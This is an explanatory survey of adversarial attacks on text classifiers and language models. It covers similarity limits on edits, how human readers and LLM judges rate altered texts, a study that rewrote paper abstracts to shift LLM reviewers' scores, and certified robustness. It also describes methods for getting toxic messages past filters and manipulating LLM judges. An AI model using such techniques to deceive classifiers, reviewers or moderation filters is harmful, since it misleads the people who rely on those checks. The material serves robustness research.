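Two sentences seldom mean exactly the same thing. "Terrific" and "good" are both praise, but they differ in strength, and whether the difference matters depends on the task. A classifier that labels text only as positive or negative should treat the words alike, but one that predicts a star rating should distinguish them.

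Similarity is also harder to use than exact equivalence because it is not transitive. If one graph is a renumbering of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is a renumbering of the third. But small differences in meaning add up. "Good" is close to "fine", "fine" to "passable", and "passable" to "mediocre", yet a "mediocre" film is not a good one. Likewise, if each replacement turns a sentence's embedding by 20 degrees in the same direction, neighbouring versions always have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but after three replacements the similarity to the original is only 0.5. An attack must therefore compare each new text with the original, not with the previous version.

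Researchers have no exact rule, so they combine several approximate limits. The table lists the usual ones, each with an example of a change it can fail to exclude.

| Limit | What it checks | A change it can allow |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted replacements | whether a new word is on a list of similar words | "worst" to "largest" |
| Share of words changed | how many words differ | "not" to "now" |
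| Sentence-embedding similarity | whether two texts have similar vectors | "men are sitting" to "women are standing" |
| Language-model probability | how ordinary the wording is | "a good film" to "a bad film" |
| Grammar checks | parts of speech, or the number of errors | "profit rose" to "loss rose" |

Combining the limits excludes more bad changes than any single limit does, but a bad change can still satisfy all of them. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a long review changes only one word, preserves part of speech and fluency, and barely moves the embedding of the whole text. Only the list of permitted replacements could exclude this change, and some lists of similar words include opposites.

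### A smallest change that depends on the attack

The limits also allow a new definition of the smallest change. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, divide them into two groups. Rules about which edits are possible define a set A of permitted texts, and a distance function G measures how far each of these texts is from the original. The size of the smallest successful change is then

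min { G(x, x′) : x′ ∈ A and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

This has the same form as the minimal-norm problem, but both A and G now depend on the attack. Four well-known attacks make different choices:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Distance limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearest word embeddings | word-embedding distance, sentence similarity |
| BAE | a language model's suggestions | sentence similarity |
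| PWWS | WordNet, a database of word meanings | none |
| Improved genetic algorithm | nearest word embeddings | word-embedding distance, share of words changed |

Raina and Gales ranked film reviews and tweets by the size of the smallest change that TextFooler found, then ranked them again using BAE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.03 and 0.17 for the three models they tested. If both attacks measured a property of the text and the model, the rankings would have been similar. The sizes were not comparable either. Raina and Gales called a text "attackable" if TextFooler's change was below 0.15, but had to lower the threshold to 0.03 for BAE to get a similar number of attackable texts.

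The attacks also succeeded on different texts. On film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, the four attacks had success rates from 63.9% to 80.7%, but at least one of them succeeded on 96.1% of the reviews. Some reviews seem harder to attack in general, since 3.9% withstood all four attacks, whereas only about 0.3% would have if the attacks had failed independently. Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement between attacks to their different sets of permitted edits. Differences between the searches may also contribute, since each search gives only an upper bound on the smallest change.

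### Two limits for text

For text, Kuleshov and colleagues used two distances at once, one for meaning and one for wording:

‖v − v′‖₂ < γ₁ and |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂

Here v and v′ are the sentence embeddings of the original and altered texts, and P is the probability that a language model gives to a text. Each sentence embedding is the average of word embeddings trained to place synonyms close together. In the experiments, the team applied the limit on meaning word by word. A replacement had to be among the 20 nearest words and have the same part of speech. They set γ₂ to 2, so the probabilities of the two texts could differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. They dropped this limit for spam because spam messages are often ungrammatical already.

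An average of word embeddings is a crude measure of meaning. It ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have a distance of zero between them. The distance also depends on the length of the text. Replacing a word with one at distance 1 moves the average by 0.1 in a text of 10 words and by 0.01 in a text of 100. A limit of 0.05 would rule out that replacement in the short text but allow at least four like it in the long one.

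The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers on Yelp reviews. The attack typically replaced about 10% of the words.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Random replacements | Adversarial replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Convolutional network, words | 94.2% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| Convolutional network, characters | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.8% |

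Random replacements made little difference, just as random noise makes little difference for images. The size of the adversarial effect is less certain than it appears from the table, because Kuleshov and colleagues report an LSTM accuracy of 5.9% on the same task in a separate comparison of search methods, compared with 33.2% here, and do not explain the difference.

Even within the limits, the attack could change what a text said. One review complained of "the second worst thai food" the writer had ever eaten. The attack replaced "worst" with "largest" and, later in the review, described chewy meat as "succulent". These edits removed some of the evidence for a negative label, and the naive Bayes classifier changed its label from negative to positive. In news articles, the attack changed "Monday, March 16" to "Thursday, March 16", which kept the topic and grammar but made the date wrong.

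### Why harmless synonyms can change a label

Kuleshov and colleagues also offer an explanation of why replacing a word with a synonym can affect a classifier. In a limited set of training texts, some neutral words appear more often under one label by chance. If "definitely" is more common in positive reviews and "certainly" is not, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" pushes a classifier towards "positive" without changing the meaning.

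The number of such words can be large. Suppose a training set has a million words, divided equally between two labels, and a vocabulary of 10,000 neutral words that are all equally common. Each word should appear about 50 times under each label. Let t be the smallest log-ratio between a word's two frequencies that counts as a misleading correlation, and σ the standard deviation of this log-ratio across words, which is about 0.2 here. The expected number of misleading words is

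V × (1 − Φ(t/σ))

where V is the number of neutral words and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With t = 0.2, about 1,590 of the 10,000 words will appear at least 22% more common under the positive label. With ten times as much text, σ falls to 0.063 and the number drops to about 8. (The bound that Kuleshov and colleagues prove uses a smaller σ and guarantees only 228 such words in the first case.)

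This explanation fits rare words and small datasets, but not the DNA results from the same paper. The naive Bayes classifier for DNA used only 256 features, the possible patterns of four nucleotides, and was trained on 100,000 sequences. Each pattern would have appeared thousands of times, so chance would have had little effect on what the classifier learned. It had probably learned real differences between mouse exons and partly random sequences, and the synonymous codons altered those differences. This supports the suspicion that some of the altered sequences did look less like mouse genes.

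### Thresholds in current use

Researchers still use limits of this kind to test large language models. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (September 2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, studied language models that review scientific papers. They rewrote the abstracts of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, left the rest of each paper alone, and compared the review scores. They kept a rewritten abstract only if it met two conditions:

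- Its perplexity under GPT-2 was at most 1.2 times that of the original.
- Its similarity to the original was at least 0.85 according to BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the individual tokens in two texts.

The perplexity limit is much looser than the limit of Kuleshov and colleagues for all but the shortest texts, because it applies to the average token and theirs applies to the whole text. The perplexity of a text of n tokens is e^(−log P/n), so a ratio of 1.2 allows log P to fall by 0.18 per token. For 11 tokens the total is 2, the same as the older limit. For an abstract of 200 tokens it is about 36, so the new text can be about 10¹⁶ times less probable than the original. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different language models.

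The rewriting followed six strategies, such as using more complex wording, adding detail and placing more emphasis on the paper's social value. With one fixed instruction per strategy, most of the seven reviewing systems gave slightly lower scores on average. However, the change differed between papers that had originally scored above the system's average and those that had scored below it. The table shows the mean change in score for each group after the abstract's wording became more complex.

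| Reviewing system | All papers | Originally above average | Originally below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.04 | −0.17 | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.45 |
| OpenReviewer | −0.10 | −0.53 | +0.59 |
| TreeReview | +0.01 | −0.32 | +0.13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker papers are more vulnerable to manipulation. They turned off random sampling, so the same text always got the same score, and they argue that this rules out regression to the mean. But it only removes variation between repeated scorings of the same text. If scores also depend partly on incidental word choices, many low-scoring papers will have wording that happened to lower their scores, and almost any rewriting will raise those scores on average. The table would look much the same even if the new wording were no more persuasive than the old.

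The experiment is better evidence that the scores are unstable under edits that meet both limits. The team also tried ten versions of each strategy on three of the systems. Of the papers whose score at least one version could raise, the single fixed version failed to raise the score of between 53% and 76%.

Some permitted edits changed the abstract's meaning, though, which a BERTScore of 0.85 does not rule out. One strategy was to prompt the rewriting model to "exaggerate contribution, impact and novelty". An abstract that claims more than the original has a different meaning, and a careful reviewer could reasonably score it differently.

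### When the similarity model makes the mistake

An attack that uses a similarity model succeeds when the altered text changes the classifier's label and its similarity score is above a threshold. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a success can therefore reveal an error in either model. In one example, a classifier predicts whether a sentence follows from the statement that two bearded men are sitting side by side. The attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but the similarity score was high enough for the usual procedure to count this as a classifier error. Morris calls a text that the similarity model wrongly scores as similar a second-order adversarial example.

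Morris tested similarity models with two attacks to measure how often this happens. One attack replaced words with synonyms to change a classifier's label. The other replaced at least three words with their opposites and tried to keep the similarity score high. Morris ran both at many similarity thresholds and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. With a good similarity model, the synonym attack succeeds often at thresholds where the antonym attack still rarely does. The model's score is the area under the curve, rescaled so that the maximum is 1 and a useless model scores 0.

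Across nine combinations of classifier and dataset, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents a whole sentence as one vector, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and did worse in all nine. Morris concluded that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual" as a limit on adversarial examples, which casts doubt on the similarity threshold in the study of reviewing systems. This is not conclusive, because Morris tested short sentences with swapped words, while the later study rewrote whole abstracts. A threshold of 0.85 also means different things for different similarity models, since each has its own scale.

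Replacing three words with their opposites does not always reverse a sentence's meaning, so the antonym attack may overstate the errors in similarity scores. One of Morris's examples begins with a film that "may please those who love" loud pop songs. In the altered version, the film may displease those who hate them. The two opposites largely cancel out, so a high similarity score for that part of the sentence is reasonable.

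Text length is a problem for sentence encoders, as it is for averaged word embeddings, because changing one word has less effect on the vector of a longer text. Morris notes that TextFooler reduces the problem by comparing only a window of 15 words around each replacement. Researchers have also surveyed people to test whether their judgments agree with these scores.

### The worst case for two models

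*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, June 2026) analyses mathematically how much an attacker can gain when one model scores similarity and another is the target. The attacker tries to move the target model's embedding of a text as far as possible while moving the scoring model's embedding by at most a budget η.

Text does not change continuously, so they imagine that it does in the neighbourhood of one sentence. Let the vector u describe a small change, with each entry giving the amount of change in one direction. For small u, each model's embedding moves almost in proportion to u, and the squared distances are approximately

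target model: uᵀAu  scoring model: uᵀBu

where the matrices A and B record how strongly each model responds to each direction. The attacker's problem is to maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η².

Making u longer increases both quantities by the same factor, so the attacker should use the whole budget and choose the direction with the highest ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu. The highest ratio is the top generalised eigenvalue of the pair (A, B), the largest number λ for which Au = λBu has a non-zero solution u. The greatest possible movement of the target model's embedding is η√λ.

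Suppose there are two directions of change, with A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(0.25, 1) and η = 0.1, where diag(9, 1) is the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared movements are then 9u₁² + u₂² for the target model and 0.25u₁² + u₂² for the scoring model.

| Direction | Longest permitted step | Scoring model moves | Target model moves | Ratio of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
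| u₁ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 36 |
| u₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The top eigenvalue is 36, so the target's embedding can move by 0.1 × √36 = 0.6. The attacker benefits because the target responds strongly to the first direction and the scoring model responds only weakly. If the scoring model did not respond to it at all, the first entry of B would be zero and the possible movement would have no limit in this approximation. A scoring model that averages word embeddings has this weakness because it does not respond to changes in word order.

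A large movement changes the label only if it goes towards the decision boundary. Let m be the distance from the target's embedding to a flat boundary, and let w be the unit vector pointing straight towards it. In the example, the smallest budget that reaches the boundary is m / √(36w₁² + w₂²). If m is 0.3, the attacker needs a budget of 0.05 when the boundary lies in the first direction and 0.3 when it lies in the second, although the top eigenvalue is 36 in both cases.

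This is the same formula as the one for a linear classifier's minimal distance, but the scoring model supplies the measure of length. It also avoids one of the problems with norms on word embeddings. Making all the target model's embeddings ten times longer would multiply both m and the possible movement by ten, so the smallest budget would stay the same.

### A test on FinBERT

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, the financial sentiment classifier that Cioboata and Bildea also studied, with a small sentence encoder as the scoring model. They used 190 sentences that all the human annotators had labelled the same way and that FinBERT labelled correctly. They obtained A and B in two ways. The first method replaced each token with a mixture of tokens, as GBDA does, and calculated how the two embeddings responded. The second generated real paraphrases, a median of 35 per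 sentence, and measured how far each one moved the two embeddings. The second method worked for 185 of the sentences.

The top eigenvalue was a very pessimistic guide. For token mixtures, it was typically about 110 times the squared movement possible towards FinBERT's actual boundary, and for paraphrases about 30 times. Most of the directions in which FinBERT's embedding moved furthest did not change its label.

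The smallest budget that reaches the boundary was more useful. Across sentences, this predicted budget had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the distance to the nearest paraphrase that changed FinBERT's label. When the researchers used it to predict which sentences had such a paraphrase within a typical distance, it ranked a vulnerable sentence above a resistant one 91% of the time.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prediction used the same paraphrases as the test. The researchers had already measured how far each paraphrase moved FinBERT's embedding, and that movement determines whether the label changes. A stronger test would estimate A and B from one set of paraphrases and predict the effect of another set.

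The predicted budget was also smaller than the real one for every sentence. This follows almost directly from the method, although Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute it to the breakdown of the linear approximation over longer distances. The calculation allows any single paraphrase or any weighted combination of them, so the predicted budget should be no larger than the best real paraphrase requires. A combination such as half of one paraphrase minus a third of another is a vector that usually corresponds to no sentence. Allowing such combinations also helps explain why up to 97% of sentences were vulnerable according to the theory, while the generated paraphrases changed the label of only 39% within the distances tested.

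More fundamentally, the local approximation becomes unreliable well before the distance at which real changes to a text begin. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari express budgets as fractions of the median distance between a sentence and its paraphrases. On that scale, the linear prediction for token mixtures was accurate up to about 0.03, but no generated paraphrase was closer to its original than about 0.25, roughly eight times further. They therefore recommend using the predicted budget to rank sentences by vulnerability, not to estimate how large a change each one can withstand.

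## Do human readers find these changes small?

Human readers often notice the changes that text attacks make, and some changes lead them to label a text differently. In a survey of 378 people, participants labelled 72% of altered reviews correctly, compared with 89% of ordinary ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the ordinary ones. These rates varied widely between attacks, and people often disagree about whether a given text looks altered.

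### Unnoticed, valid and natural

Unlike small changes to an image, nearly all changes to a text are visible to anyone who compares the two versions. At best, someone who reads only the altered version will notice nothing odd.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) therefore tests two other properties. An adversarial text is valid if readers still give it the original text's correct label, and natural if they take it for ordinary human writing. A text can have either property without the other.

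| Original | Altered | Valid | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| skip the film and buy the soundtrack | skip the films and buy the soundtrack | yes | yes |
| the dullest movies I've ever seen | the dullest cinema I've always observed | yes | no |
| the film was good | the film was bad | no | yes |
| a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike | no | no |

A change can preserve a text's meaning but still change its correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. They also point out that naturalness depends on context. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is acceptable as a sentence, but it would look suspicious in a book of Shakespeare's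 sonnets.

### Limits set by human judgement

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack and set of reviews, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one, beside its original, to ten people, who rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. They warn that asking how similar two texts are would give higher ratings, because people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words.

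The attacks also introduced grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts, according to a grammar checker. Some of these errors are rare in human writing. Mistakes like "can't compares" appeared 25 times in the original texts and 328 times in the altered ones.

The team then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler:

1. People judged whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. The team compared their answers with the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings and set the minimum at 0.9. TextFooler's usual minimum is 0.5.
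2. With that limit in place, the team generated texts at five minimum levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. People rated 100 texts at each level. At 0.98 they agreed, on average, that the texts kept their meaning, so the team chose that level.

The new version of the attack also rejected any replacement in which the grammar checker found a new error. The table compares the two versions on BERT. SNLI, like MNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs, and people did not rate the meaning of altered pairs.

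| Texts | Meaning rating, usual limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success rate, usual limits | Success rate, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. People's accuracy at telling altered short reviews from real ones also fell, from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%).

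Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But most of the drop in the attack's success rate came from the limit on word similarity. Without that limit, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, whereas removing only the grammar check never raised the rate above 16%. Berger and colleagues found that a minimum word similarity of 0.9 leaves the average word with fewer than one permitted replacement, so the low success rates partly reflect how few replacements the attack could try.

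### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews, using texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and for each one labelled it positive or negative and said whether a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the replaced words in four more altered texts, and finally compared those four with their originals. The table lists the attacks by the share of altered texts that people labelled correctly.

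| Attack | Source of replacement words | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic algorithm | word embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | word embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | word embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | word embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
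| BERT-Attack | language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All altered texts | | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

People mislabelled 28.14% of the altered texts, which Dyrmishi and colleagues take as a sign that the attacks changed how people understood the texts. But people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points. With two possible labels, the attacks could have caused that increase by reversing the apparent opinion in about 22% of texts, or by making about 44% so unclear that people guessed.

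The source of the replacement words seems to matter a lot. The four attacks that used word embeddings scored 84% to 88%, not significantly different from the originals. The other five scored between 55% and 75%. A language model suggests words that fit the context, and an opposite often fits as well as a synonym.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a much worse result and gives the same explanation. Its attack also took words from a language model, and its automatic scores were good. But when people checked a sample of the altered texts, only 7% had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample may have been unusually bad, because nearly all of it came from attacks on a model trained to resist them, and attacks on robust image classifiers tend to produce more invalid images.

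In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the number of replaced words had no measurable effect on validity, so a small number of replacements is poor evidence that a text has kept its correct label. One likely reason is that every altered text in the survey had fooled a classifier. An attack that succeeds with one replacement has often changed the word that expresses the opinion, whereas one that needs ten may have changed mostly incidental words. As the number of replacements rose, however, readers found the texts less clear, more suspicious and further from the original meaning.

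Some attacks also did well on only one of validity and naturalness. Readers suspected BAE's texts less often than average, but their labels for them were little better than guesses. The Kuleshov attack produced mostly valid texts, but readers suspected them 63.9% of the time. The faster genetic algorithm did well on both measures, but it had an advantage because it replaced at most 20% of a text's words, while most of the other attacks could replace up to 40%.

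When readers knew how many words had been altered, they found 52.38% of them. Random guesses would have found about a quarter, since the attacks had replaced roughly a quarter of the words in these texts on average. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

A surprising result about grammar may come from a mistake in the analysis. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. But the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, readers were in fact more suspicious of texts in which they saw errors. This would also explain why reported errors seemed to become rarer as attacks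 replaced more words, although a grammar checker found more errors.

### When people choose the words

Part of the problem may be that replacing single words is a restrictive way to rewrite a text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this by having 43 online workers alter 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace individual words but not add or delete any. They saw how each attempt affected the classifier, a version of RoBERTa, and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results on five-point scales.

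The table compares the workers with four algorithms. The last column covers only texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, and a negative number means the altered texts seemed slightly more natural than the originals.

| Who or what chose the words | Fooled the classifier | Share of these that kept their sentiment | Average loss of naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 |
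| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 |
| Particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 0.17 |

The people's successful texts were not significantly more or less natural than those of any algorithm, but the people fooled the classifier after an average of only 10.9 queries, compared with 293 for BAE and about 141,000 for particle swarm.

Mozes and colleagues suggest that limiting attacks to single words may be an unrealistic constraint even for people. The workers' results give this some support. In a practice task that didn't ask them to preserve meaning and grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time. When they were asked to preserve both, 90% of their failed attempts kept the original sentiment but only 58% of their successful ones did, so many of the successes probably came from changing the opinion itself.

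The task cannot be the whole explanation, however, because TextFooler fooled the classifier on almost every review and usually preserved the sentiment. Length probably helped, because a full IMDB review expresses its opinion in many places. BAE's texts kept their sentiment 82% of the time here, compared with 55.4% correct labels in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The texts in that survey were shorter, and the attacks replaced a larger share of the words.

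Rewriting whole passages gives more freedom. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people read summaries of events and judged how realistic false statements about them were. Statements rewritten to mislead people or a lie-detection model seemed as realistic as the originals. This shows that the rewritten statements still fitted the summaries, but not that their wording looked natural. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compares people and machines at this kind of rewriting. Its human participants had up to ten attempts to make a statement look deceptive to a classifier while preserving its meaning, grammar and naturalness.

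### How far readers agree

Estimates of naturalness vary widely between studies, even for the same attack. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a five-point scale, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The table shows how often readers in three studies suspected TextFooler's texts. For the 2025 study, it counts a score of 4 or 5 as suspicion.

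| Study | TextFooler's texts suspected | Original texts suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57% | 19% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 61.5% | 21.4% |
| Tonni and colleagues | 21% | 17% |

Across the four attacks that Tonni and colleagues tested, readers gave a score of 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. The team considers 27% far too low and suggests counting every score above 1 as suspicion. That raises the share of altered texts counted as suspicious to 71%, closer to the 60.33% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' earlier survey, but it also raises the share of originals to 61%. The gap between altered and original texts is ten points with either cutoff, compared with 39 in the earlier survey.

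Readers in this study also agreed very little about individual texts. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43. Random scores, drawn in the proportions that people used overall, would have matched on about 25. On average, scores were 0.61 away from the median of the three, compared with about 0.70 for random scores, on a measure that runs from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1.33. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, agreed no better on a smaller sample, so carelessness by online workers is probably not the main reason.

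Readers' expectations also affected their answers. When Tonni and colleagues told readers that most of the texts were altered, the average score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals. The warning made readers more suspicious of both kinds of text and worse at telling them apart.

People also disagree about meaning. In the study by Morris and colleagues, ten people rated each text by choosing one of five answers, and on average only 5.09 of them chose the most common answer. An average over many texts can still be informative, but one person's opinion is weak evidence that a particular change is valid or natural.

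### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use one to compare wordings of a question. A new wording passes only if it and the original imply each other. This is stricter than requiring a high similarity score, because adding or dropping a condition breaks the implication in one direction.

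They compared the judge with two people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges each accept half of the texts, they will agree on 50% by chance, so an agreement rate of 82% gives a kappa of 0.64. The language model had a kappa of 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, while the two people had a kappa of 0.634 with each other. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other.

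This is encouraging, but two people are a small sample, and people can make the same mistakes as a model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators, which would be a firmer basis for the decision.

But a judge that agrees well with people on average can still misjudge adversarial texts. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), language models used as judges agree strongly with human preferences on standard benchmarks, but subtle changes to a text can manipulate their verdicts. An attack that tries thousands of rewordings and keeps only those the judge accepts will tend to keep ones the judge accepted by mistake. Morris found the same problem with similarity models. Having people check a random sample of the texts the attack keeps would measure how often the judge was wrong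 about them.

### Does a change have to go unnoticed?

Raina and Gales say that an adversarial change must be imperceptible, and that researchers use automatic measures because human judges are slow and expensive. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject this requirement for security research. Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs the filter to accept it and the recipient to understand it. It does not matter if the recipient notices odd wording. Chen, Gao and colleagues therefore consider it more important to fool the classifier, preserve the harmful meaning and use few queries than to make small changes or write well.

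Their human ratings show that making changes inconspicuous and keeping them valid are different goals. Annotators scored altered toxic messages from 0 to 2 for how well they kept their harmful meaning. BERT-Attack, which chooses replacements that suit the context, scored 0.35 and TextFooler 0.87, while a cruder method not designed to hide its changes scored 1.98. Many of the messages that BERT-Attack got past the classifier had lost the content the classifier was meant to detect, so counting them as successes exaggerates the threat.

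*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, but when they can't be, they can make a larger change or start from a different input. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers may know that someone has altered it but don't mind as long as the content is intact.

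Naturalness matters in some cases. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a phishing email with awkward vocabulary and grammar will have little effect because people will distrust it. Tonni and colleagues give the example of fake reviews, which have to convince customers as well as pass a filter. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better if they read naturally, and say only that an attacker will sacrifice naturalness when it conflicts with more important goals.

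Both sides require validity, and Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the other criteria depend on the situation, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Naturalness is essential if readers have to trust the text. It also matters if a test is meant to show how a model will handle ordinary users, who seldom write phrases like "the dullest cinema I've always observed". The number of changed words matters in these cases only as far as it predicts validity or naturalness. In the survey of 378 readers, it helped to predict naturalness but not validity.

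## Can a classifier be proved stable under small edits to a text?

A certificate can prove that no small edit of a given kind will change a classifier's label for a particular text. The available methods either limit the edits to a list of synonyms or require a specially prepared classifier, which is usually less accurate on ordinary text. A certificate is useful only if the correct label stays the same under every edit it covers.

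Attacks give upper bounds on the minimal adversarial distance, and certificates give lower bounds. If an attack succeeds with three edits and a certificate rules out any successful attack with two or fewer, the minimal distance is exactly three.

The most direct proof is to test every text within the distance. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher did this in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) for single-character edits to items from AG-News, a collection of news stories in four topics. An item can have up to 85,686 neighbours at distance 1, and testing them took 15 to 29 seconds per item on average, depending on the model. At distance 2 there are billions of neighbours, which made the test impractical. Other certificates avoid the enumeration by proving a limit on the effect of any edit.

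### Boxes around words

Interval bound propagation follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose each word has a two-entry embedding (u, v), and a classifier computes the score u − v, where a positive score means praise. Suppose also that an attacker can replace "good" with "fine" or "decent".

| Word | u | v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
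| fine | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| decent | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The smallest box around the three words runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in u and from 0.1 to 0.4 in v. The score is lowest at the corner with the smallest u and the largest v, where it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since 0.2 is positive, none of the replacements can change the label. The bound is lower than the true minimum of 0.3 because no word lies at that corner. In a larger network, we compute each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. To find the lowest result, we multiply each positive weight by the lower end of its input range and each negative weight by the upper end. A ReLU raises any negative end to zero.

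The method fails if an attacker may use any word in the vocabulary. Adding "awful" at (0.1, 0.9) stretches the box from 0.1 to 0.9 in both directions, and the score can then be anything from −0.8 to 0.8. Limiting the attacker to one replacement does not help, because it could be at any position. Every position therefore needs the large box, and together the boxes allow every word to change at once. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the boxes contain every sentence of that length. The proof would succeed only if the classifier gave all those sentences the same label. The boxes also cover a fixed number of positions, so they can't represent insertions or deletions.

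### What a synonym list adds and assumes

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) made the boxes small by allowing each word only a short list of replacements. The list contains up to eight of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to keep words with opposite meanings apart, and a language model removes replacements that make the text much less probable. An attacker may replace every word that has a list. The median IMDB review still has 10³¹ permitted versions, but the method needs only one box per word.

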